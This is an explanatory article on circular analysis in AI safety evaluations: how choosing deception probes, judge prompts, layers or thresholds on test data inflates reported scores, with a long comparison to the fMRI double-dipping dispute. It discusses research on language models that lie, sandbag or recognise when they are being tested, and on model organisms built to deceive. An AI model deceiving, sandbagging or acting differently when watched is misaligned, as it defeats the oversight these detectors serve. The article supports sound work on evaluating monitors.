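# Circular analysis in AI safety evaluations: detectors tuned on the models and data that test them

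## What circular analysis is and how safety detectors are scored

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose an analysis and to report its result, when the choice affects the result. Suppose a team wants a tool that flags lies by a language model. It trains twenty versions, tests them all on the same 100 labelled transcripts, and reports the best score. Suppose also that the versions are equally good, and that each would score 0.70 at telling deceptive transcripts from honest ones if tested on unlimited transcripts. On 100 transcripts, their scores vary by chance, so some score 0.66 and others 0.76. The team publishes 0.76. On 100 new transcripts, the chosen version would score 0.70 on average, because it came first only by chance on the original set. The difference of 0.06 is the selection inflation, the amount by which a chosen option's score exceeds its expected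 score on fresh data.

The term comes from brain imaging. In 2009, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, gave the condition that separates harmful reuse of data from harmless reuse. Reuse distorts a result whenever the reported statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is nothing to find. For a lie detector, the null hypothesis is that its scores have no relation to whether the model lied. All twenty versions would then have a true score of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, but the highest measured score would still tend to be above 0.5 because the team selected on the same number it reported. If the team had picked the fastest version instead, the choice would have been unrelated to the noise in the scores, and the team could have reported that version's score on the same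 100 transcripts without bias.

Dependence between selection and testing can be hard to see. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of a researcher who selects data by the sum of two conditions and then tests their difference. The sum and difference are unrelated if the noise is independent and both conditions have the same amount of data, but unequal amounts can bias the test. The same problem can arise when a team keeps the model layers with the largest sum of average scores on deceptive and honest transcripts, then reports the gap between the two averages. If single scores have independent noise of variance σ², and there are n_D deceptive and n_H honest transcripts, the covariance between the sum and the gap is σ²(1/n_D − 1/n_H). With 50 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts, this is positive. Some layers are kept because noise raised their deceptive average, so the reported gap is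 too wide. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the researcher who reuses data.

### Building a detector, step by step

A detector is any tool that scores a model or its outputs for misbehaviour. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A judge is a language model prompted to label or score another model's outputs. A red-team classifier labels whether a test prompt drew a harmful output from a model, which determines how many attacks count as successes. All go through roughly the same stages, and at each stage the team can take a selection step, meaning any choice it makes after seeing results.

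The team first collects labelled transcripts. Natural examples of a model scheming against its developers are scarce, so teams create substitutes by prompting a model to lie or by training a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known flaw for detectors to find. The labels are less reliable than they look. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that calling a transcript strategically deceptive is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may only be reacting to the name, with no intention to deceive.

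Choosing which questions and models to keep is also a selection step. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth when it lied. The study also dropped one model organism that did not lie consistently enough to produce training data. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the scores describe models that lie reliably about things they demonstrably know.

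To train a probe, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, to act as an honest person or as a deceptive one. They recorded the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens (word fragments) so that the probe could not simply detect whether the statement turned out true. They then trained the probe, a logistic regression, to tell the two instructions apart.

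The next step is to choose the settings. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, training facts, layers and rules for which tokens to average. The instruction pair alone explained 70.6% of the variance in scores, against 2.7% for the layer. A team therefore has more to gain from searching over instruction pairs than over layers, but these figures don't show how much of the best pair's lead is luck. A judge's prompt can be tuned in the same way. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran sample evaluations and kept clarifying their judges' instructions until the judges rarely disagreed with the human authors. This is good practice, but an agreement rate computed on those same sample runs would be too high.

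A probe outputs a continuous number, so it also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of a model's replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Their judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and they set the cut-off at 8 by rule of thumb, without tuning. A team that picks the threshold with the highest accuracy on the test adds another selection step.

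### The scores

The last stage is reporting the results. Most reports lead with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working alarm needs one, so the relevant figures for an alarm are the true positive rate (the share of bad examples it flags) and the false positive rate (the share of good examples it flags by mistake).

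A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false positives low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs with the threshold set at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. The choice between two defensible thresholds therefore changed the catch rate by a factor of three. Calibration errors can also change the catch rate substantially. Cooney and colleagues replicated a well-known deception probe with a reported catch rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in the released calibration code, the rate was 73.2%.

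The standard defence against selection inflation is to split the data into three sets. The team fits the detector on a training set, chooses settings and thresholds on a validation set, and uses the test set only for the final score. Cooney and colleagues tuned on 3,000 samples built from 20 system prompts, and tested on about 5,000 samples built from 128 other prompts and different trivia questions. A split like this protects the score only in the ways that the test set differs from the data used for fitting and tuning.

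### Four levels of independence

A test can be new in its examples, scenarios, models or source of labels, and a test that is new in one of these ways may not be new in another.

At the level of examples, independence means that no transcript used to choose the detector is also used to score it. Natarajan and colleagues break this rule in one part of their study. For each of ten deception datasets, they ran every candidate probe from one family and reported the best score on that dataset, labeling it an oracle. Oracle selection uses the test labels to choose the probe, so it gives an upper bound on performance rather than an estimate. The oracle's mean AUROC was 0.797, against 0.721 for a single probe chosen on held-out samples. The gap reflects both luck and a real gain from matching each probe to one kind of deception, and the two averages alone are not enough to separate them.

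A detector can be tested on new transcripts that come from a scenario it was trained on. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Their baseline probe, trained only on bare factual statements, averaged 0.689 across the ten. A probe trained within a scenario can learn any difference between the lies and the honest answers there, including quirks of wording that don't indicate lying elsewhere. Their single chosen probe has a milder overlap, because they chose it using held-out samples from three of the ten test datasets. On those three, it was tested on new examples from scenarios already used to choose it.

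If the same AI models appear in a detector's training and test sets, the detector can score well by recognising the models. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a made-up medical case. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings. If the recordings are split at random into training and test sets, a program can diagnose everyone perfectly, because its training data already include a healthy person who walks at exactly 0.4. If all of a person's recordings stay on one side of the split, accuracy falls to about 50%. In real smartphone data on physical activities from two people, Saeb and colleagues found an error rate of 2% when they split recordings at random and 27% when they kept each person's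 recordings together. The same problem can arise with four AI models, two of them model organisms that lie. A probe that learns to recognise each model's activations will seem to detect lying, but it will have learned nothing that applies to a fifth model.

Overlap in the source of the labels is the easiest to miss, because it can remain even when the examples, scenarios and models are all new. Cooney and colleagues checked that their model organisms held the hidden beliefs they denied by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and discarded cases where the belief did not appear there. One of the detectors they tested was a judge that also reads the chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the share of good examples correctly passed) on the model organisms was 0.82, far higher than that of the other detectors.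 They attribute part of that lead to the checking procedure, which kept only the lies that such a judge can detect.

### Circularity and distribution shift

A detector can score poorly on new data because of distribution shift rather than circularity. Distribution shift means that the data a detector meets in use differ in kind from its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives an example. Probes trained on one source of deceptive answers scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a test of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on data from each target scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 under cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. All three targets therefore contained information that probes could use to detect deception, but the first probes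 had learned a direction that did not carry over, so their low scores accurately measure poor transfer.

A score inflated by selection will fall on fresh data from the original source, whereas a detector that suffers only from distribution shift will keep its score there and do worse only on data from other sources. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They took explicit measures against circular analysis while searching for scenarios that provoke misbehaviour, and they also cautioned that results from these contrived scenarios might not hold in natural ones.

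*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out a disagreement over what a split by person measures. Max Little, a reviewer of the original paper by Saeb and colleagues, objected that holding out whole people creates a distribution shift. Because people differ, the test set contains patterns that the training set lacks, and the low score may reflect that gap rather than the program no longer being able to recognise individuals. Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool will face new people, so the score should reflect the gap. Their reply seems right for diagnosis, but Little's practical suggestion is still useful. He proposed running both splits and treating a large difference as a warning that the program may be recognising individuals.

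### The claim decides

Whether a given overlap counts as circular depends on what the team says its score shows. Brain researchers had already faced this question when they debated whether independent data must come from new people. Yarkoni (2010), in *fourteen questions about selection bias, circularity, nonindependence, etc*, sides with the statistician Tom Nichols, who holds that only data from different individuals are sure to be independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues answer that repeating an experiment on the same group gives an independent replication for that group, provided the noise is independent. The two answers are compatible because Nichols is considering claims about people in general, for which each person is one draw from a population, while Kriegeskorte and colleagues are considering claims about the people who were scanned.

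In his exchange with Little, Gaël Varoquaux puts the same point in terms of expected error. Let Z be the individual each record comes from, which here is the AI model that produced each transcript. A claim about one model m requires estimating E[error | Z = m], and transcripts from m belong in both the training set and the test set. For a claim about models in general, the estimate is the average of that error over all the values Z might take, and no model's transcripts may appear in both sets.

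A company that calibrates a detector on the model it will deploy, and tests it on new transcripts from that model, can validly use the score as evidence that the detector works on that model. If it offers the same score as evidence that the detector works on language models in general, the analysis is circular. For the wider claim, each model is a single data point, and the company has used its only one for both calibration and testing. Cooney and colleagues trained their probes separately for each model they studied, which suits claims about each of those models. Showing that the same training method will produce a working detector on a future model requires testing the method on models that were not used to design it.

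The same rule applies to scenarios: a bank that wants to catch one kind of concealed trade can fairly train and test on that kind. Narrowing the claim helps less at the other two levels. A score inflated by reused examples accurately describes only those examples, and the team already had their labels. Testing a judge on labels drawn from the chain of thought shows only that the judge agrees with the chain of thought, which is of little use against a model that doesn't reveal its lies there.

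## The dispute over double dipping in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen while a person in a scanner does a task. The image is made up of small cubes called voxels, usually between 40,000 and 500,000, and the scanner records a value for each one every two or three seconds. Most of the brain is active during any task, so researchers look at a contrast, meaning the difference in a voxel's signal between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns. They test the contrast in every voxel and group those that pass a threshold into a region of interest. Then they average the signal across the region to report how strongly it responds. If both steps use the same scans, some voxels pass the threshold partly because of noise, and selecting them inflates the average, just as selection inflates the score of the best of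 twenty lie detectors.

### Demonstrations on data with no effect

Kriegeskorte and colleagues started from a real experiment in which people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex revealed the category of the object and which judgement the person was making. They used all the scans to select every voxel in that region whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the scans only after this selection, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category and the judgement more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, they got equivalent results.

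The researchers separated the training runs from the test runs, but only after using both to select voxels. The selection favoured voxels that happened to behave consistently across all the runs, so a pattern learned from the odd runs was bound to appear in the even ones. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that original finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

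Their other demonstration shows that a strict threshold doesn't solve the problem. They simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels in which 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the active region with the contrast A − D, using a threshold so strict that pure noise would produce a region only 5% of the time. Then they tested, on the same data, whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so about 5 simulations in 100 should have given a significant result at the 5% level, but 20 did. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to pass the threshold when noise had raised their response to A, and the same noise then made A look stronger than B.

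Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted number. For the same reason, the 42% figure is a poor guide to how many AI safety results are wrong.

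Under their proposed policy, a researcher first asks whether the study needs a selected region at all, because results can often be reported for every voxel with a correction for the number of tests. If it does need one, and the researcher cannot show that the final statistic is independent of the selection, they should select on one part of the data and measure on another, or use cross-validation and redo the selection from scratch in each fold. The policy treats publishing the circular result with a visible warning on the figure as a last resort.

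### Correlations that looked too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) wrote *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* after noticing published correlations between brain activity and personality that seemed too high to be true. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a small visual area to angry speech.

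Their argument rests on a standard result about noisy measurements. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, how well it correlates with itself when researchers repeat it. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and Vul and colleagues estimated that the reliability of voxel measurements rarely exceeds 0.7. Even if a trait and a brain area were perfectly correlated, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, which they round down to 0.74. This is a limit on the average, and a single small study can exceed it by luck. But the literature contained many values above it, which luck can't explain unless something was selecting the lucky results.

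The methods sections were too brief to show how the correlations had been computed, so Vul and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and got replies about 53. In 28 of the 53, the researchers had computed a separate correlation with the trait for each voxel, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the correlations above the limit came from these studies.

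A simulation showed that this procedure could produce high correlations from noise alone. Vul and colleagues generated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 imaginary subjects and 10,000 voxels that had no relation to the trait, and kept the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. With ten subjects, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to reach that threshold, so every voxel they kept had a high correlation by construction. Averaging these voxels raised the correlation further by cancelling noise that was uncorrelated with the trait, and the resulting scatter plots looked convincing. They got a similar result when they compared ten days of temperatures on an Alaskan island with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange. The instruments they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, but there is no reason to expect that correlation to continue after those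 ten days.

Circular selection can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues examined, activity in one brain area correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another area showed 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the first area for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could have produced the same contrast. A team would make the same mistake if it picked one probe for its score on model X and another for its score on model Y, and concluded from those scores that the two models represent lying differently.

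### The replies

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that Vul and colleagues had misunderstood the method. They said that researchers run a single test, in which they correlate the trait with every voxel and correct for the number of voxels tested, to find the regions where a correlation exists. The value they then report for each region, on this account, only describes what they found. Lieberman and colleagues argued that the survey could not show otherwise, because Vul and colleagues had asked researchers only how they plotted their data. Lieberman also complained, in remarks published by the British Psychological Society, that the survey had left out about 50 correlations, most of which went against its argument. Vul and colleagues blamed clerical errors in an early draft and restored the missing values. In the corrected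 version, the largest correlations still came mostly from circular analyses.

In their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, Nichols and Poline (2009) also thought Vul et al. had overstated their case. They objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results, because they thought it cast unfair suspicion on sound methods of testing. They agreed that researchers must correct for multiple tests and should describe their methods properly, but the field already knew this.

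This defence is right about the significance test. A researcher who tests 100,000 voxels at p < 0.05 should expect 5,000 to pass by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so that each voxel has to reach p < 0.0000005, and the probability that any voxel passes by chance stays below 5%. A region that passes is good evidence that some correlation exists there. But only a higher measured correlation can pass a stricter threshold, so the correction also makes the reported correlation more inflated. Lindquist and Gelman write in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* that, with a proper correction, the finding of a nonzero correlation stands, but its reported size is badly inflated.

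Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Jabbi and colleagues, whom Lindquist and Gelman quote, said the key question was often "whether and where in the brain such correlations may exist". Vul and colleagues answered that a correlation is interesting because of its size. A correlation of 0.96 would mean that one brain area accounts for 92% of the variation in anxiety, which would be a major discovery. With a correlation of 0.1, the area would account for only 1%, and the correlation could arise because anxious people drink more coffee.

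The defence also depends on doing the correction properly, and some researchers had not. The study of social rejection accepted any cluster of at least 10 neighbouring voxels that each reached p < 0.005. Vul and colleagues simulated noise with the same scan settings and found such a cluster in nearly every run. They still found one in 60% of runs when the brain filled only a tenth of the scanned volume. Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back* noted at the time that this error was far more serious than ordinary circularity but much rarer, with two known cases. Even a correct threshold controls false positives only in the test used for selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used such a threshold in their simulation, and a later comparison in the chosen region still gave four times as many false positives as it should have.

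### Low power

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed with Vul and colleagues that the correlations were inflated but disagreed about the cause. He thought it was low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, and imagined a study that follows their advice but still has this problem. The researcher uses anatomy to choose ten brain regions before scanning 20 people, so the choice doesn't depend on the data. The true correlation with the trait is 0.4 in every region, and the researcher tests each at p < 0.005 to allow for the ten tests. Each region has only a 13% chance of reaching significance. With 20 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result is an overestimate. In 10,000 simulated tests, the significant correlations averaged 0.69.

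Yarkoni also gave evidence that correlations were weaker in larger samples. A study of 14 people had found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate. A follow-up with 53 people found a correlation of −0.28. He knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8 or higher.

Low power and selection are better seen as parts of one mechanism than as rival explanations. In Yarkoni's example, the ten correlations taken together are not inflated, as he says. The inflation appears when the researcher uses the same data to pick out the significant correlations and to estimate their size. A small sample makes the noise large, and selection turns that noise into a bias in one direction. His example does show that the advice needs one correction, because choosing regions independently is not enough if the researcher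 then reports only those that reach significance. A fresh measurement is unbiased if the researcher reports it whatever the result.

### The joint paper and later practice

In 2010, five participants in the dispute published *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They included Kriegeskorte and Vul, who had warned about the problem, and Nichols, who had called Vul's case overstated. Each answered the same 14 questions in 100 words or fewer, and together they listed the answers they could all accept. They agreed that circular analysis was a problem in the field, that slight distortions were common and severe errors less common, that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that drawing statistical conclusions from a circular analysis is never acceptable.

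Kriegeskorte and Vul still opposed publishing any circular estimate, while Nichols would allow one if it was clearly labelled and a valid test had detected the effect. They also disagreed about how much harm circularity did. Vul guessed that between a third and a half of published fMRI papers contained some slight distortion. Nichols thought circularity produced very few false positives and that neglect of multiple testing did far more harm. Scanning one group to locate an effect and another to measure it would avoid circularity but double the cost, and Nichols doubted that researchers could afford this because "Life is too short and research budgets too limited".

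Later work has supported Yarkoni on sample size. He and Wager, who had defended the field in 2009, wrote *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* (2017) with Cremers. They simulated two cases, one where a trait has strong links to a few brain areas and one where it has weak links to many. Data from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, looked much more like the second. In that case, studies of 20 to 30 people have very little power, and their results vary widely when researchers repeat them. Yet the median study still had only about 23 participants, according to a survey reported in The Transmitter's *Power shortages dim results of many neuroimaging studies*, while reproducible links between brain scans and behaviour required thousands. The low power that makes selection so harmful therefore persisted after the agreement of 2010.

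### The dead salmon and the untrained network

Another warning from 2009 has been remembered longer outside neuroscience. Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond. The analysis did not correct for multiple tests, so the salmon is strictly speaking an example of false detection, not double dipping. Both errors involve searching thousands of noisy measurements without accounting for how many were searched.

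Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, apply the lesson to research on the inner workings of AI models. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. When they ran 300 film reviews through it, some features of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers can preserve information about a review's words, which a probe can then use.

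They therefore propose comparing a probe with the same method applied to randomised networks, as well as with guessing. The researcher builds B random copies of the model, trains a probe on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. On labelling words by part of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. A deception probe that did equally well on an untrained copy of its model might still be a usable filter for suspicious wording, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the model represents its own lies. If the team repeats its whole search for the best layer on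 every random copy, the significance test can also account for that selection.

The analogy with brain imaging is closest where a team has many candidate features and few examples. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a linear boundary in 100 dimensions can separate 100 data points perfectly even when both groups come from the same distribution. A layer of a modern language model has thousands of dimensions, and a set of labelled lies may contain only a few hundred examples. Researchers generally accept that a probe's score on its own training examples is therefore worthless. Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard selecting features as a cruder form of the same fitting, in which each feature gets a weight of one or zero. Picking a layer after seeing the test scores is a smaller error of the same kind, but it is much easier to overlook.

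The analogy with brain imaging is limited because the two kinds of research have different purposes. A brain researcher can still claim that an effect exists somewhere, even if its size is overestimated. For a team building a lie detector, the size of the effect is the main result, since nobody would deploy a detector knowing only that its AUROC is above 0.5. Inflated estimates, which Nichols could tolerate if they were labelled, are therefore a more serious fault in a detector evaluation than in a brain map.

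A remedy is also often cheaper in AI research than in brain imaging. Méloux and colleagues note that AI researchers have full access to the system they study, can intervene on any part of it, and can build a null version of it, none of which is possible with a living brain. They can often generate new data as well. Once a team has chosen its probe, it can sample another thousand transcripts and test the probe on them for far less than the price of a second round of scans, so Nichols's objection about budgets is much weaker here. But sampling supplies only new examples, and new models with known flaws, new scenarios and trustworthy labels are much harder to produce.

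## Picking the best probe or threshold on the test data

A team that picks a layer, an instruction pair or a threshold by its test score will report a score that is too high. The excess can be negligible or larger than the effect under study. It depends on how noisy each score is, how many candidates the team compared and how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated.

### The size of the inflation

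Suppose K probes all have the same true AUROC, A. On a finite test set, probe number i gets the score

A + s × Z_i

Here s is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, and Z_i is a standard normal variable, a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since A and s are the same for every probe, the winner is the probe with the largest Z. Its expected score is A + s × m(K), where m(K) stands for the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. The selection inflation is therefore

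s × m(K)

For a single probe m(1) is 0, so a team that tests only one has nothing to correct.

The standard error of an AUROC comes from a formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982. For n_D deceptive and n_H honest transcripts,

s² = [A(1 − A) + (n_D − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n_H − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n_D × n_H)

with Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). Q1 approximates the chance that two random deceptive transcripts both outscore one honest transcript, and Q2 the chance that one deceptive transcript outscores two honest ones. The formula needs these terms because the AUROC compares every deceptive transcript with every honest one. With 100 of each there are 10,000 comparisons, but a single odd transcript affects 100 of them at once.

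If 16 probes each have a true AUROC of 0.70 and the test set has 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts, Q1 is 0.538 and Q2 is 0.576, so the standard error s is about 0.037. The expected maximum of 16 independent standard normals is 1.77, so picking the best probe inflates the reported AUROC by about 0.065. The team reports about 0.765 for a probe that will score about 0.70 on fresh transcripts.

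| Probes compared | m(K) | Inflation, 100 transcripts per class | Inflation, 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.119 | 0.038 |

Using ten times as many transcripts removes about two thirds of the inflation, while cutting the search from 1,000 probes to 16 removes less than half.

Probes tested on the same transcripts usually make similar errors, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each Z is the sum of a part that all the probes share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which probe wins, so the inflation comes only from the separate parts and shrinks to s × √(1 − ρ) × m(K). At a correlation of 0.85, it falls from 0.065 to about 0.025, and with 1,000 transcripts per class as well, it falls to 0.008.

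Some test procedures are noisier than the Hanley–McNeil formula implies. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for social bias, reports that an AUROC pooled over cross-validation folds is 1.4 times as noisy as one from a single held-out split. With that much noise, the inflation in the example would be 0.091. The same study recommends scanning all layers because a scan recovered up to 0.06 of AUROC. Picking the best of 16 unrelated layers on 200 transcripts can be expected to raise AUROC by about that much through chance alone.

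Real candidates also differ in quality, and this makes the winner's score more trustworthy. Let their true AUROCs vary with standard deviation τ. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the winner leads the average candidate by m(K) × √(s² + τ²), and the share of this lead that comes from luck is

s² / (s² + τ²)

When s is 0.037 and τ is 0.10, the best-scoring of the 16 probes has a true lead of about 0.17 over the average probe, and its score is inflated by only 0.02. Inflation is greatest when all the candidates are equally good.

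The formula also shows when choosing on the test set does no harm. One detector in the study by Cooney and colleagues reads a model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They compared three wordings of the question and kept "did you lie?", which had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.79 for each of the others. Their main results use the same scores they used to choose the wording, so the analysis is circular. But each score uses about 5,000 samples, so its standard error is near 0.005, and picking the best of three should inflate the chosen wording's score by less than 0.005.

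### Why training scores can't guide the choice

A team that wants to spare its test set can't simply pick the probe with the best training score, because a linear probe with enough dimensions fits any labels, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues pointed out. Suppose there are n transcripts, each with an activation vector of d numbers, and n is no larger than d. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Unless one transcript's vector happens to be an exact weighted sum of others, the equation Xw = y has a solution for every possible list of labels y, namely

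w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

A probe with weights w gives each training transcript exactly its label, +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest. Its training AUROC is 1.0 even if coin tosses decided the labels, in which case its AUROC on new transcripts will be 0.5.

Teams usually penalise large weights when training a probe, but this doesn't make the training score informative. In *Intention Collapse* (2026), two probes on a Mistral model both had a training AUROC of 1.00. On the test data, the probe for science questions had an AUROC of 0.86, while the one for school maths problems had 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79. That interval includes 0.5, the score expected from chance, so the maths probe may have learned nothing.

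The study also retrained its probes on shuffled labels and got test AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53, close to the expected 0.5. This check can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can expose selection on the test data only if the team repeats its whole search on the shuffled labels and reports the best result. *Intention Collapse* also limited the problem by fixing in advance which layers it would report.

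### Choosing the layer

Training a probe on every layer of a model takes little more work than training one, so researchers can easily choose the layer by its results. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs that a model's answer is wrong, reports the highest AUROC across layers and states that it used no further held-out data to choose the layer.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the effect of choosing a probe's layer on the test data. They trained probes on four small models to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones, using textbook-style questions. They then tested the probes on held-out questions rewritten as patient messages, clinical notes and casual internet prose. When they reported the layer that did best on the test questions for each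 model and style, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 from textbook style to the others. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, it fell by 0.160, so choosing with the test labels had understated the drop by about two fifths.

The difference may not all be luck, since the best layer for reading clinical notes may differ from the best layer for textbook prose. But a team without labelled clinical notes can't find that layer, so it should expect a drop of 0.160. Mishra and colleagues defend their choice of layer as stable because a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's. When layers score this closely, choosing the wrong one makes little difference on the data used to choose, but luck is also most likely to determine which one scores best.

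The choice affects one of Mishra and colleagues' main conclusions. They report a drop of 0.21 when the probes move to a different set of exam questions, roughly twice the drop from a change in style, and a drop of 0.12 when they move to a third set. They measured both of these drops between question sets at a layer fixed beforehand. Measured the same way, the drop from a change in style is 0.160, which is three quarters of the first figure and more than the second. Mishra and colleagues are right that the largest drop stays the largest under every rule, but a change in style hurts their probes more than the headline comparison suggests.

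Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, has a similar problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of 15 to 47 layers in about 35 open models and reported the best layer for each model. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the best of 25 layers had an AUROC of 0.675, while the average over layers was 0.501. They read a large gap between the best and average scores as a sign that particular layers hold the signal, but uninformative layers could also produce such a gap if one scored well by chance. With no signal, the best of 25 independent layers would have an average AUROC of 0.58 on 100 examples per class and 0.66 on 25 per class.

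If a few layers really held the signal, they should also perform best on other data. Nayan and colleagues tested ten Gemma models on a second dataset, and the best layer was within one layer of the original best in only three of them. In the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it moved from layer 46 to layer 2. Rewording the original questions left the best layers almost unchanged, but the reworded questions probably share whatever chance features favored those layers in the first place. The second dataset also differs in kind from the first, so some of the shifts could reflect a real change in where the useful information lies.

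They also plotted each model's best probe score against a single score for how well the model recognises tests in its answers. The probe score was higher for almost every model, and they concluded that models contain more information about being tested than their behaviour shows. But the probe score was the best of up to 47 attempts, while the behavioural score came from one, so part of the gap would appear even if the two measures carried equal information. Chance in the sampling of test questions could not explain their strongest result, 0.860 from 15 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, unless the test set was very small.

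Even without sampling error, an arbitrary direction in activation space can line up by chance with an irrelevant difference between two groups of texts, such as their length, and its AUROC will then be far from 0.5 however large the test set is. Searching over layers gives more chances to find such a match. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probes for conflicts between what a model reads and what it remembers, and AUROCs as low as 0.18 fell within the range that arbitrary directions produced. In one comparison with such directions, the paper's most promising layer had a p-value of 0.009 on its own and 0.19 after adjustment.

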